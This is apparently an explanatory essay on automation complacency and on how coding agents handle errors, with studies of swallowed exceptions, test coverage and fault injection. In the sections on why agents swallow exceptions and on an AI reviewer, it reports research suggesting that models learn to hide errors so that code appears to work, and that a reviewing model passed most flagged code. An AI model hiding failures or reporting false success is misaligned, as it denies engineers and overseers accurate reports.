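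In the stock service, the first of these would be an engineer who never opens the database. In the second, she opens it, sees that its figures differ from the site's, and decides the database must be lagging. In the third, she opens it, skims the column, and closes it satisfied. A rule that makes engineers open the database before they close a complaint would help only with the first. Asking her to write down the number she found might help with the third, because she would have to read it.

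The evidence is mixed on whether people check less when the automation does more for them. Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the actions to take, and one that carried them out after the participant confirmed. The signs of complacency and automation bias were about the same for all three. They also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on pilots whose aircraft were collecting ice. Wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was.

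Combining aids can create a further problem if one of them directs people's attention. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulation of air traffic control in which participants had a simple aid that highlighted aircraft and a more advanced one that automated more of the task. Participants were worse at noticing that the advanced aid had failed when the highlighting had failed too, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to decide where to look. The same problem could occur with alert rules and an AI model that reviews alerts, since an engineer checking the model will probably start from the alerts.

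### Moray and Inagaki on how much checking is enough

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed failures, because someone who divides attention optimally among several tasks will still miss some. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than the optimal strategy required.

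In the flight simulation, a fault stayed visible for ten seconds. A person who looks at the gauges exactly every 30 seconds and recognises every fault on sight will catch one fault in three, and the constant groups in 1993 also caught 33 per cent. Their score is therefore compatible with perfectly diligent checking every 30 seconds. Whether such checking was complacent depends on whether 30 seconds was too long a gap.

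How often someone should look for faults depends on how many points looking gains and loses. Let uncorrected faults arrive at a rate of λ per second and stay visible for *w* seconds. Catching one gains *V* points, and each look loses *c* points because the aircraft drifts off course in the meantime. Someone who looks every *T* seconds, with *T* no shorter than *w*, catches a fraction *w*/*T* of the faults and gains (λ*wV* − *c*)/*T* points per second. If λ*wV* is smaller than *c*, looking loses more points than it gains, so it is best never to look. If λ*wV* is larger, it is best to look every *w* seconds, since looking more often catches no more faults.

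The better software left two faults uncorrected in 600 seconds, so λ*w* is 1/30, and looking was worthwhile only if catching a fault was worth more than 30 looks. The worse software left seven, which lowers the threshold to about nine looks. Above the higher threshold, the best plan for both is to look once every ten seconds. This agrees with the result of Bagheri and Jamieson's model in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. The three tasks counted equally in the Toronto replication, but that does not tell a participant how many seconds of bad steering are equivalent to one missed fault.

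Silent failures in an online shop do not disappear after ten seconds as they do in the simulation, and the best interval between checks does depend on how rare they are. A single check is worth making when the chance that something is wrong, multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, exceeds its cost. With the costs and failure rate assumed earlier for the stock service, a $5 check that finds a failure might save three hours of losses, or $3,000. At 03:00, an hour after the last check, the chance that something has broken is about one in a thousand, so a check is worth $3 and the engineer can reasonably skip it. If she has a customer's complaint at 08:00 about a lamp that was not in stock, the chance might rise to one in twenty. The check is then worth $150, and skipping it would be a mistake.

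I think Moray and Inagaki's objection to the 1993 detection scores succeeds, though later work partly answers it. When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to existing data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation checked it less efficiently than the others did. Their checking also became more efficient over time, which the two researchers considered inconsistent with complacency. So there is some evidence that people check too little, but not that they grow steadily more careless.

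Another standard for verification, from the life-support experiments, is whether the participant opened all three readings needed for a diagnosis. But this standard ignores the time and effort that checking takes. If the aid is right 95 times in 100 and the participant has other work waiting, skipping the third reading may be a sensible risk.

### Is complacency only a label?

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is a folk model, an everyday notion that looks like an explanation but isn't one. Writers explain it by substituting another broad term, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, instead of breaking it down into measurable parts, so no observation could disprove a claim of complacency. People also extend the term from the settings in which researchers first used it to any accident that involves a computer.

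For example, saying that the FirstEnergy operators dismissed the phone calls because they were complacent would add nothing to the description, since the only evidence of their complacency would be that they dismissed the calls.

The best reply is that researchers have since done much of what Dekker and Hollnagel asked for. They have measured how long people go between looks and counted the readings that people opened. Evidence can also disprove the claim. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that people with an aid would miss more failures, but reported that people with the aid did not miss more. The prediction for the constant low group in Toronto also failed.

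This supports treating complacency as something researchers can define and measure in a laboratory, but not using the word in an accident report when there is no record of where anyone looked. Alberdi (2009) makes the related point that the term "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause and so lead to the wrong remedy. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause of behaviour that looks over-reliant. In the *Royal Majesty* case, someone who concluded only that "the officers relied too much on the GPS" might never have asked why nobody had connected the external alarm.

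### What carries over to on-call engineers

The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to software services. Participants in the flight simulation met an uncorrected fault every few minutes, while a service may go months without a silent failure. Even the aid in the radar experiment, which missed one conflict an hour, failed far more often than that. Thackray and Touchstone said in 1989 that their results could not show what would happen at very low failure rates, and that finding out might require long field studies with failures introduced on purpose. One might expect people to do worse as failures get rarer, but nobody has measured this over months.

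Engineers have longer to notice a failure. Participants had ten seconds before a gauge returned to normal, whereas the stock service was still wrong six hours later, and anyone who compared its figures with the database would have seen the error. But the participants were sitting in front of the display and knew that supervising it was part of their job. An engineer on call is asleep or writing other software, and has to decide, some time in the week, to spend ten minutes on a check that nobody has asked for. The attentional account was not developed to explain such choices. Still, its basic idea seems likely to apply, which is that work that causes obvious problems when neglected displaces work that does not.

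Expertise probably protects engineers less than they would hope, given how the pilots did, although neither the pilots nor the students were programmers. An experiment from 2026 did test programmers, who had to check a coding agent's work. Engineers can also change the monitor, which no participant could do. A pilot who distrusts a warning system can only watch it more closely, but an engineer can write a second program that compares the shop's figures with the database every five minutes, so her attention matters much less.

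When a participant in the Toronto replication missed a fault, the gauge reset itself and nobody told the participant, much as the stock service can recover from a fault without the engineer knowing. Manzey and colleagues found that experiencing a failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of good results does, but people have to know that the failure happened. If the stock service had already lost its database on three other nights, and the connection had come back each time before a customer complained, the engineer would count all three as good nights. In the life-support studies, people who had never seen the aid fail were the most likely to accept its diagnoses unchecked, which is the main argument for exposing people to failures during training.

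## Error handling written by coding agents

Whether people find out about a failure depends largely on how the program handles errors. The stock service's health check reported "healthy" without testing anything. A check can also contact the database, as it should, and still never report a failure.

### A connection check that always succeeds

Suppose the team asks its coding agent for a real test of the database connection, and the agent writes this:

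```python
last_status = "healthy"

def check_database():
    global last_status
    try:
        database.ping(timeout=0.2)
        last_status = "healthy"
    except Exception:
        pass
    return last_status
```

The `ping` line sends a trivial request and waits up to 0.2 seconds for a reply. When the database is up, the reply arrives in about 5 milliseconds. The next line stores "healthy", Python skips the `except` block, and the last line returns "healthy".

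The function counts a database reply after 150 milliseconds as a success, even though that is thirty times the usual delay, and doesn't record how long the reply took. If the reply would take 500 milliseconds, the timeout raises an exception after 200 milliseconds. Python then skips the line that stores the status and jumps to the handler, which does nothing. The last line returns the status stored by an earlier check, "healthy".

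When the database is gone, the connection either fails at once or times out. Both failures raise an exception, and the function returns "healthy" again.

No line ever stores anything but "healthy" in `last_status`, although the variable looks as though it could record a failure. If the service starts while the database is off, the first check still returns "healthy" because that is the starting value. The handler also hides mistakes in the check itself. If the agent had misspelled `ping`, every call would raise an exception, and the function would report "healthy" without ever contacting the database.

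A health check that reports "healthy" whether the database is up or down can still build up an excellent record. If the database is available 99.9 per cent of the time, the check is right that often. But its report is not evidence of whether the database is up. If a customer's complaint has raised the chance of a fault to one in twenty, the chance is still one in twenty after the engineer reads "healthy".

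*Beware LLMs pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a similar function as typical of what language models write. The function queries a database and returns 0 if the query fails. It logs a warning, but the calling code can't distinguish a real zero from a broken connection, which could be disastrous if the number is a price in a shop. A misspelled table name would also produce a zero, and testers might not notice.

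### A version that reports the failure

```python
last_success = None

def check_database():
    global last_success
    start = time.monotonic()
    try:
        database.ping(timeout=0.2)
    except (TimeoutError, ConnectionError) as error:
        log.error("database check failed: %r", error)
        return {"status": "failed", "error": repr(error),
                "last_success": last_success}
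    last_success = time.time()
    return {"status": "healthy",
            "seconds": time.monotonic() - start}
```

If the database replies within 200 milliseconds, this version returns "healthy" and the response time. An alert rule can now use that time to detect slower replies, such as one that takes 150 milliseconds, that still count as "healthy". If no reply comes in time or the connection fails, the function logs the error and returns "failed", the reason, and the time of the last success. An engineer still has to diagnose a timeout, because the database could be either slow or missing.

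The handler catches only the two kinds of exception the programmer expects (assuming the database library uses Python's standard ones). A misspelled `ping` raises a different kind, which passes through to the calling code and shows up the first time anyone runs the check. The calling code must also set the right status code, because if the health page returns "failed" with a code that means success, a monitor that reads only the code will miss the failure.

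A single lost message will now produce a "failed", which isn't worth paging anyone about. The alert rule can require three failures in a row, which leaves each one on record, whereas retries inside the function would hide the first two. Where retries do belong in the code, Third Bit's *Now What?* (2026), a workshop on error handling, advises limiting the number of attempts and the total time, and retrying only operations that are safe to repeat, such as pinging a database but not charging a customer's card.

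The LessWrong post recommends giving coding agents standing instructions to pass errors up to the caller and never invent a default value when something fails. A commenter suggests also having the agent reread its changes afterwards and replace placeholder values with descriptive errors, since a model that breaks an instruction while writing code can often catch the mistake on review. Both recommendations rest on personal experience, and neither writer gives data on how well they work.

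### When a fallback is legitimate

The corrected check has no fallback because its purpose is to report the current state, and an old status can't do that. A fallback can make sense for a stock count, since a count from ten minutes ago is usually still right and a shop may reasonably prefer it to an error page.

How long the old figure stays useful depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a sale earns $15, a sale the shop can't fulfil costs it $30, and the old figure is right with probability *p*. Selling on the old figure earns an average of 15*p* − 30(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive while *p* is above two-thirds. If one product in twenty sells out each hour, *p* falls to two-thirds after about eight hours. On these numbers, the stock service was right to keep selling from 02:10 until 08:00, but it should have sent an alert, and it should not have been able to continue this way for a week.

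A legitimate fallback therefore needs an age limit, and it has to disclose that the value is a substitute, how old it is and why the program used it. The shop's page could show "in stock as of 02:09", and the service could count its fallbacks so that an alert rule can use the count. The disclosure also has to reach a program or person that will act on it. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* marked its estimated positions as invalid, but the autopilot ignored the mark.

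Some fallbacks lose very little. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* suggests answering queries from read replicas, which are copies of the database, and holding new orders in a queue while the main database is unavailable. The shop should still tell the customer that it has received her order but not yet processed it. AWS is more sceptical in its article on fallback. It accepts that a rarely used fallback may be a fair trade-off for a program on one machine, but warns that a bug in such code can go unnoticed for years and have much worse consequences in a system spread over many machines.

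### Bad error handling before coding agents

Programmers wrote handlers like the first one above long before coding agents existed. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 92 per cent of these, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Bad error handling played a part in only 25 per cent of the other failures.

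Many of the mistakes were simple. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error. In another 8 per cent, a handler caught too many kinds of exception and shut down the whole cluster over a minor one. In 2 per cent, the programmer had left the handler unfinished, with a note such as "TODO". A further 23 per cent involved mistakes specific to the system, but any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed them.

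The shutdowns show the risk of overcorrecting. In one case, a programmer wanted data servers to stop if they were running an incompatible software version. But the handler caught every exception, so a brief glitch in the central server brought down every data server. An agent told to "fail early and visibly" could make the same mistake.

Yuan and colleagues counted a handler that only logs an error as ignoring it, and nearly all the ignored errors were of this kind. In one case, the HBase database failed to split an oversized part of a table. The handler logged "split failed" and the program carried on, although the old part was gone and the new parts did not exist. Data was lost, and the log line only helped people work out how afterwards.

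The researchers also found comments explaining some of the empty handlers. One programmer wrote "Will never happen" about an exception that could occur. Another wrote "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." When the researchers ran their scanner, Aspirator, on its own code, they found five empty handlers they had added only to make the program compile.

The researchers started from failures, so their sample excluded handlers that worked and bad handlers that never ran. The 92 per cent figure therefore does not mean that most bad handlers cause outages.

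### Comparing agents' files with people's

People write bad error handlers too, so the question is whether agents write more of them. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) compared 955 files from coding agents with the same number from people, matched by programming language and file size. The agents' files came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Parris ran a scanner that analyzes code without running it on both groups. The scanner has 15 checks, 13 of them automatic, for patterns such as swallowed exceptions and reports of success after a failure.

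| Measure | Agents' files | People's files |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity findings per file | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| – JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| – Python | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| – TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| Failures on exception handling | 263 | 185 |
| Failures on safeguards relaxed outside production | 23 | 13 |
| Failures on unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |
| Failures on degraded output presented as reliable | 43 | 45 |
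| Failures on scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Failures on ambiguous return values | 30 | 32 |

The agents' files had 1.8 times as many high-severity findings as people's files, and the largest gap in the number of failed checks was in exception handling. People's files did worse on background tasks, and the two groups were roughly level on three other checks. For the connection check, the study is evidence that agents write `except Exception: pass` more often than people do, but not that they more often return an old value as though it were current.

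The failure counts appear to be numbers of files. If so, 28 per cent of the agents' files and 19 per cent of the people's contained a flagged handler, a ratio of 1.4. The 1.8 ratio counts every finding, so a few files with many findings can change it substantially. In an earlier pilot with 300 files per group, one human-written file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in the human TypeScript sample. Agents and people were about even in Python in the pilot, but Python had the largest ratio in the later study. Agents did worse overall in both studies, but the figures for each language are unstable.

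The 955 agent-written files also came from only 135 projects, about seven per project, while the human-written files came from 279. Files from the same project tend to be written in similar ways, so these 955 files provide less evidence than 955 files from separate projects would.

Parris designed the scanner to find the patterns his hypothesis predicts. The result isn't circular, because he ran the same scanner on both agents' and people's code, and a rule that was merely too strict would raise both counts. But he developed the checks while watching agents write code, so they may detect an agent's way of swallowing an exception better than a person's. If both groups swallowed exceptions equally often, the scanner would have to detect people's cases at only 70 per cent of the rate for agents' to produce counts of 263 for agents and 185 for people. That is possible, though it would be a large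 difference for a pattern as simple as an empty handler.

Parris acknowledges that a flagged pattern is not always a defect. The scanner labels certain patterns "high severity" without measuring the harm they cause. Results from Yuan and colleagues' scanner give some idea of how far such labels can be trusted, though it looked for a much narrower set of mistakes. Of its 615 warnings on nine systems, the researchers judged 121 to be definite bugs, 379 to be bad practice with uncertain consequences, and 115, or 19 per cent, to be false alarms. In some of the false alarms, the handler was empty but the next lines dealt with the error. False alarms could explain the gap in Parris's study only if they were more common in the agents' files.

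The most serious weakness is that Parris did not match files by domain, framework or role in the system. A file that connects to databases and payment services needs more error handling than a file of the same length that sorts lists. If the agents' files contained 40 per cent more handlers, and the same share of handlers was bad in both groups, the gap in exception handling would be about the same as the one reported. Measuring bad handlers as a share of all handlers would test this, but the study counts them by file.

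Agents also differ from one another. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people. Within 90 days of acceptance, developers had reversed 6.1 per cent of changes by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5 per cent by Devin and 11.5 per cent by people. Agents' changes were less likely than people's to contain patterns linked to security flaws, such as passwords written into the code (2.9 against 4.6 per cent). Kraishan did not examine exception handling, and reversals are a poor guide to silent failures because developers reverse a change only after noticing a problem. But the results count against the general claim that agents write worse code, and they suggest that Parris's average for all agents may not describe any particular one. Kraishan's data end in July 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced those agents.

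### Why agents might swallow exceptions

Parris's explanation, which he calls the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis, is that training can reward models for hiding errors. After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding outputs that people or automated tests rate highly. A crash is easy to see and earns a low rating, but a program that suppresses the error and returns a plausible result may earn a good one, because a rater would have to look closely to spot the problem. Over many rounds, the model would learn to write code that appears to work.

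Several practitioners have reached similar conclusions. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) complained that training had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions". The LessWrong post attributes the behaviour to training that penalises crashes and failed tests.

Suppose a pass in training earns one point and a failure none. Let *g* be the share of training tasks in which an exception occurs, code that swallows it passes, and code that lets it through fails. Let *f* be the share in which a test requires the exception to reach the caller, so that swallowing it fails. Swallowing exceptions then earns *g* − *f* more points per task on average, so training favours it whenever *g* is larger than *f*. Tests for errors are scarce in ordinary projects, so *f* may well be small, but neither Parris nor the LessWrong post measures either quantity.

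Parris also has not compared a model before and after this stage of training on the same programming tasks, an experiment he lists as future work. The evidence so far is that agents' files contain more of these patterns, which causes other than this training could also explain.

One such cause is imitation, since models learn from code that people wrote, including handlers like those Yuan and colleagues found. Imitation alone would explain why agents write bad handlers, but not why they would write them at a higher rate than people do, unless the models learned from worse code than Parris used for comparison.

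Another possible cause is missing context. The right response to an exception often depends on what the calling code can do about it, and that code may be in another file. In *CATCHALL*, Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to write handlers for Android apps. The best earlier method produced code that passed the project's tests on the first attempt 25 per cent of the time. Supplying the chain of calls around the code, the exceptions it might raise and examples from other projects raised this only to 29 per cent, so the extra context did not help much. In the researchers' main example, one method threw the exception again where the app needed to recover from it. That is the opposite of swallowing the exception, and a model trained to avoid crashes at all costs would be unlikely to do it.

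Coding agents may swallow exceptions because of the rewards used in training, because they lack context, or both. If rewards are a cause, a model should swallow more exceptions after training than before, even with all the relevant code in view. If missing context is a cause, the model should swallow fewer when it can see the calling code.

### An AI reviewer that passed most of the flagged code

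A team that can't read all of its agent's code may ask a second model to review it. Parris tried this with MiniMax-M2 on parts of the business system where he had first noticed the pattern. The clearest results come from three files that the model reviewed one at a time. The scanner recorded 22 failed checks in these files, and the model passed 17 of them. It agreed with the scanner on most of the checks in one file and on none in the other two.

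Parris also reports that the scanner produced 44 findings for every one from the model, which matches the ratio in a group of 28 files where the scanner had 222 findings and the model had five. This group is weaker evidence than the three single files because longer prompts could exceed the model's limit and lose part of the text.

Parris treats the scanner's results as correct and describes each disagreement as "suppression" by the model. The model could have been right every time only if 17 of the 22 flags were false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were 19 per cent, as it was for Yuan and colleagues' scanner, about four flags would be false and the model would still have missed at least 13 of the 18 real problems. But AIRA's checks cover less clearly defined problems than empty handlers, so its false-alarm rate could be much higher. To measure that rate, someone would have to judge the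 22 cases by hand without knowing which tool gave which result.

Parris infers that AI reviewers tend to conceal failure, as he says AI programmers do. The evidence covers only three files and one reviewing model, which is too little to establish this. It does show that an AI reviewer can pass code that triggers a long list of warnings from a simpler tool, and a team that sees only the AI reviewer's result will not know about those warnings.

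### Tests that never reach the handler

Tests could catch a bad handler that every reviewer missed, but only if they trigger the error it handles. A test of the original `check_database` with a working database runs every line except the handler, and passes.

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. About half of those that changed the program itself included no changes to the tests. For the 1,877 accepted pull requests whose tests they could run, the researchers recorded which of the agents' new lines the tests executed. The tests missed 81.0 per cent of the new lines in Python `try`-`except` blocks and 86.0 per cent of those in Java `try`-`catch` blocks.

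The Java figure is based on only 43 lines, compared with 1,356 for Python. Even if those 43 lines were independent, the true Java rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 93 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater because the lines are not independent, since a test that never triggers an exception misses every line of the handler.

In Python, tests missed error handling only somewhat more often than the rest of the code. They also missed 63 per cent of new assignments and 74 per cent of new method calls. In Java, tests missed only 16 per cent of assignments, so the neglect of error handling stands out much more, though there is very little Java data.

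When agents changed tests in a Python pull request, the changes improved coverage of the new code only 22.5 per cent of the time. Most of the other pull requests added tests, but those tests ran code other than the new lines. A reviewer who sees the new tests pass could easily conclude that the change works, even though the tests have not run it.

Dipongkor and colleagues had no human-written pull requests for comparison. People also neglect error handling. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha and colleagues, 2021) measured 27 long-established Java libraries. In the median library, tests ran 82 per cent of all instructions but only 45 per cent of those in exception-handling blocks. The agents' Java code did worse. However, Lima and colleagues chose mature, well-regarded projects and measured whole libraries, not recent changes, so the two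 studies don't show whether agents test their error handling less than people do.

A test can also run a line without checking what it does. A test could switch the database off, call the original `check_database`, and confirm only that the function returns without crashing. It would run the handler, raise the coverage figure and pass. To catch the mistake, the test has to check that the function returns "failed".

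## AI-generated services tested with injected faults

To learn what an operator would see during a failure, someone has to run the whole system, break part of it on purpose and read its logs, because a test of a single function shows only what that function returns. In *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Chongqing University and Microsoft did this with services that coding agents had built from 200 written specifications. They searched the logs for fault signals, meaning explicit evidence that a particular fault has occurred. Depending on the model, they found a signal for 4.95 to 13.99 per cent of the planned faults.

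### How the researchers broke the services

Each specification described the architecture of an application, such as a shop, a travel site or a health service. A coding agent turned it into a set of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. The agent ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the same prompts for each model. The researchers deployed each system on Kubernetes, software that runs programs on a group of machines and replaces any program that stops. They checked that the system was healthy, sent it a steady stream of requests, and then injected faults with Chaos Mesh.

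The researchers used 13 kinds of fault. Some killed or slowed a component, such as the database or the cache, and others overloaded the processor, corrupted network traffic or set the clock wrong. The researchers planned 1,615 faults per model, leaving out those aimed at components an application lacked. For each kind, they listed which log messages would count as evidence of the fault. When they killed the database, for example, a "connection refused" message counted, but an ordinary record of a customer's request did not.

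| Model | Systems that ran | Signals, all planned faults | Signals, systems that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 151 of 200 | 4.95% | 6.56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 154 of 200 | 6.32% | 8.28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 136 of 200 | 13.99% | 20.62% |

The lower set of rates includes faults planned for systems that never ran. A team would notice that such a system was not running, so the last column is closer to what an on-call engineer faces. Even in that column, the best model's logs contained a signal for only about one fault in five. That model also built the fewest working systems. Models that are better at building working software may therefore not be better at making its failures visible, though three models are too few to establish this.

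### Faults with and without an error to log

The rates for each kind of fault pool the three models and again include systems that never ran:

| Injected fault | Signals / cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream service returns errors | 14 / 51 | 27.45% |
| Service killed | 122 / 600 | 20.33% |
| Cache down | 55 / 321 | 17.13% |
| Cache slow | 46 / 321 | 14.33% |
| Message queue slow | 18 / 198 | 9.09% |
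| Network delay | 53 / 600 | 8.83% |
| Database down | 32 / 420 | 7.62% |
| Message queue down | 15 / 198 | 7.58% |
| Database slow | 25 / 420 | 5.95% |
| Upstream service slow | 3 / 51 | 5.88% |
| Corrupted network traffic | 10 / 555 | 1.80% |
| Processor overload | 8 / 555 | 1.44% |
| Clock skew (wrong time) | 7 / 555 | 1.26% |

Tao and colleagues explain the pattern by whether a fault produces an error by itself. When an upstream service (one that the program calls) fails, the program receives an error code and only has to log it. A wrong clock produces no error. In one of their examples, a system with a skewed clock kept logging requests and success codes but nothing about the time. To log that fault, the program would have to compare its clock with another one, and somebody would have had to think of that check in advance.

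This explanation fits the two ends of the table better than the middle. A dead database refuses connections just as a dead cache does, yet cache failures left a signal more than twice as often. Perhaps some handlers swallowed the database errors, or Kubernetes replaced the database before many requests had failed. The study doesn't show which. The figure for upstream failures is also imprecise, since with 51 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 17 and 41 per cent.

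Many of the systems logged a great deal, but their logs rarely showed which component had failed or how. The stock service's web server could easily have logged every page it delivered. The engineer who opened the log at 08:00 would then have found thousands of lines since 02:10, each recording a success. Reading them would probably have made her more confident in the service.

### Doubts about the matching rule

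The rule is deliberately strict and requires explicit evidence of the fault. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss partial or indirect signs that an experienced engineer would recognise. They argue that comparisons between models remain fair because they applied the same rule to every system. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the true rate is 14 per cent or 40.

The result for killed services suggests that the procedure missed some evidence. For that fault, any sign of a restart or start-up counted. Programs usually log something when they start, and 441 of the 600 systems ran, so one would expect several hundred matches, but the researchers found 122. Either most of these services started without logging anything, or the search missed lines that were there, for instance by reading the killed copy's log instead of its replacement's.

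The rule could also produce false positives, because a word like "timeout" can appear in the log of a healthy system. Tao and colleagues do not report how often matching lines appeared without a fault.

The denominator may matter more than either problem, because Tao and colleagues counted every planned fault, including some that probably did no harm. For example, network software resends corrupted data, and a busy processor may slow a page by an amount nobody notices. Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2019), in *How Bad Can a Bug Get?*, injected 911 programming mistakes into OpenStack, a large system for managing cloud computers, and 47.3 per cent of them caused no visible failure. If half of the faults in the agents' systems were also harmless and left no signal, the best rate among systems that ran would rise from about 21 to 41 per cent, and more than half of the harmful faults would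 still leave no signal.

Other test systems suggest that harmless faults need not be so common. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) is a set of practice failures for AI agents that diagnose faults, built on two standard demonstration applications. It rejected only 46 of 800 planned faults for having symptoms that were unstable or impossible to diagnose. However, diagnosis could use more than logs, and an AI model designed each fault to be diagnosable, so the low rejection rate doesn't show how visible failures usually are.

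### Evidence outside the logs

Tao and colleagues searched only logs, on the grounds that agents' systems often had incomplete traces and metrics or none. Logs are an odd place to look for some of the 13 faults. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) describes fault collections in which the evidence for an overloaded processor is the container's processor-usage metric and the evidence for a network delay is the latency metric. Kubernetes can measure processor use without any help from the code the agent wrote. A team with ordinary dashboards would therefore catch some of the overloads that Tao and colleagues recorded as invisible, but would be less likely to catch a wrong clock or a stale stock figure that way.

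Agents have also had trouble adding the other kinds of evidence. For *Benchmarking OpenTelemetry*, the software company Quesma asked 14 models to add distributed traces to existing programs, using tasks meant to be easy for a reliability engineer. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, succeeding 29 per cent of the time, followed by GPT-5.2 at 26 per cent. The results, announced in January 2026, are for older models than those in the July study.

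Stronger models have since replaced those in the July study too, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with the newer models. The rates describe three models in mid-2026, and there is no good basis for guessing how much a newer model's rates would differ.

### How human-written systems compare

The study injected no faults into human-written systems, so it can't show that agents make failures less visible than people do. Older experiments give some idea of how visible failures are in human-written software. Pecchia (2011), in *On the Use of Event Logs for the Analysis of System Failures*, planted common programming mistakes in the Apache web server, the MySQL database and OpenDDS, a messaging system. He counted a failure as logged if the log contained any line that did not appear in normal runs. Cotroneo and colleagues required a message marked as an error or as critical,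 because OpenStack logs many warnings when nothing is wrong.

| System | Mistakes injected | Failures | Failures logged | Logged failures per mistake injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 8,200 | 1,101 | 34.2% | 4.6% |
| OpenDDS | 4,123 | 1,023 | 48.1% | 11.9% |
| MySQL | 43,139 | 15,102 | 35.6% | 12.5% |
| OpenStack | 911 | 480 | 91.5% | 48.2% |

The last column uses every injected mistake as the denominator, just as Tao and colleagues use every planned fault. By this measure, Apache, OpenDDS and MySQL fall roughly within the agents' range, while OpenStack is far above it. The comparison is crude because most injected mistakes in the first three never caused a failure, whereas killing a database is likely to disrupt a program. On the other hand, these studies counted any abnormal line or error message, while the agents' logs had to identify the fault.

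Failure logging in human-written software varies too much between systems for a single "human" rate to serve as a yardstick. *Detection of Software Failures through Event Logs* (Pecchia and Russo, 2012) reports experiments on three systems, in which how well logs reported the same type of failure varied greatly from one system to another. This is partly because of architecture. MySQL runs a separate process that watches the database server, and it recorded nearly all the server's crashes, but when the server hung without crashing, the log showed it only 6 per cent of the time. *What Logs Should You Look at When an Application Fails?* (Pecchia, 2014) reports a similar pattern in an air traffic control system, where the operating system's logs caught almost all crashes but did badly on failures that didn't stop the software. Human-written software often failed to log its failures long before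 coding agents existed, especially when it kept running.

Tao and colleagues compared agents' work with people's more directly, though without running the code. They took 1,223 pieces of code from 18 established projects, deleted the logging and other monitoring statements, and asked agents to put them back. They scored both the placement and the content of the agents' statements from 0 to 1, with higher scores for matching the original and lower scores for adding to it. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.55 for placement and 0.36 for content. It often logged something in the same place a person had, but recorded different information.

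When explicitly asked to improve observability, GPT-5.5 wrote 4.9 logging statements per piece of code instead of 2.1, and its content score fell to 0.26 because most of the extra material matched nothing in the original. Examples from the same file raised the score to 0.38. The content score only compares words, so an agent that wrote "charge rejected" where a person had written "payment declined" would get no credit. The human version also isn't necessarily the best one. Tao and colleagues note that engineers often add logging statements after a failure has shown them what was missing. An agent that reads the finished code sees the statement but not the incident that prompted it, which may be why it learns where logging usually goes more readily than what to record.

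### Written guidance for the agents

If agents lack that experience, a team could try giving it to them in writing. Tao and colleagues studied about 200 code changes that experienced engineers had made to diagnose or fix real failures, and condensed them into a set of instructions for the agent, called a "skill". These included logging around every call to a dependency and recording timeouts, retry counts and the cause of each exception. With the skill, the share of planned faults that left a signal rose from 4.95 to 13.62 per cent for GPT-5.5, from 6.32 to 7.31 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 13.99 to 16.53 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

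GPT-5.5's rate nearly tripled with the skill, which is a text file, but six faults in seven still left no signal. The gains for Claude and Gemini may not reflect better logging. Tao and colleagues do not report how many systems ran with the skill, and a system that runs can log more than one that doesn't. If the skill had only raised the number of working Claude systems from 154 to about 177, or of Gemini systems from 136 to about 160, the overall rates would have risen by the same amounts. More working systems can't account for GPT-5.5's gain, because even if all 200 of its systems had run, its old logging would have produced signals for only about 6.6 per cent of faults.

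### Logging in real projects

In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in the same established open-source projects. The data came from the AIDev dataset, which Parris also used. Agents changed logging less often than people in 45 of 77 projects (58.4 per cent) and more often in 29. In the typical project, the gap was about 16 per cent.

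The size of the changes could explain some of this. Among pull requests that touched logging, the median agent change was 1,279 lines and the median human change was 2,770. If people keep the large jobs for themselves, their changes will touch logging more often even if both groups have the same habits. The study also found that agents resembled people in how they logged errors and how often they put log statements inside exception handlers. Agents more often fell short on informational messages, such as a note that an operation has finished. These messages matter for silent failures, because a missing "stock updated" line may be the only sign that an update has stopped.

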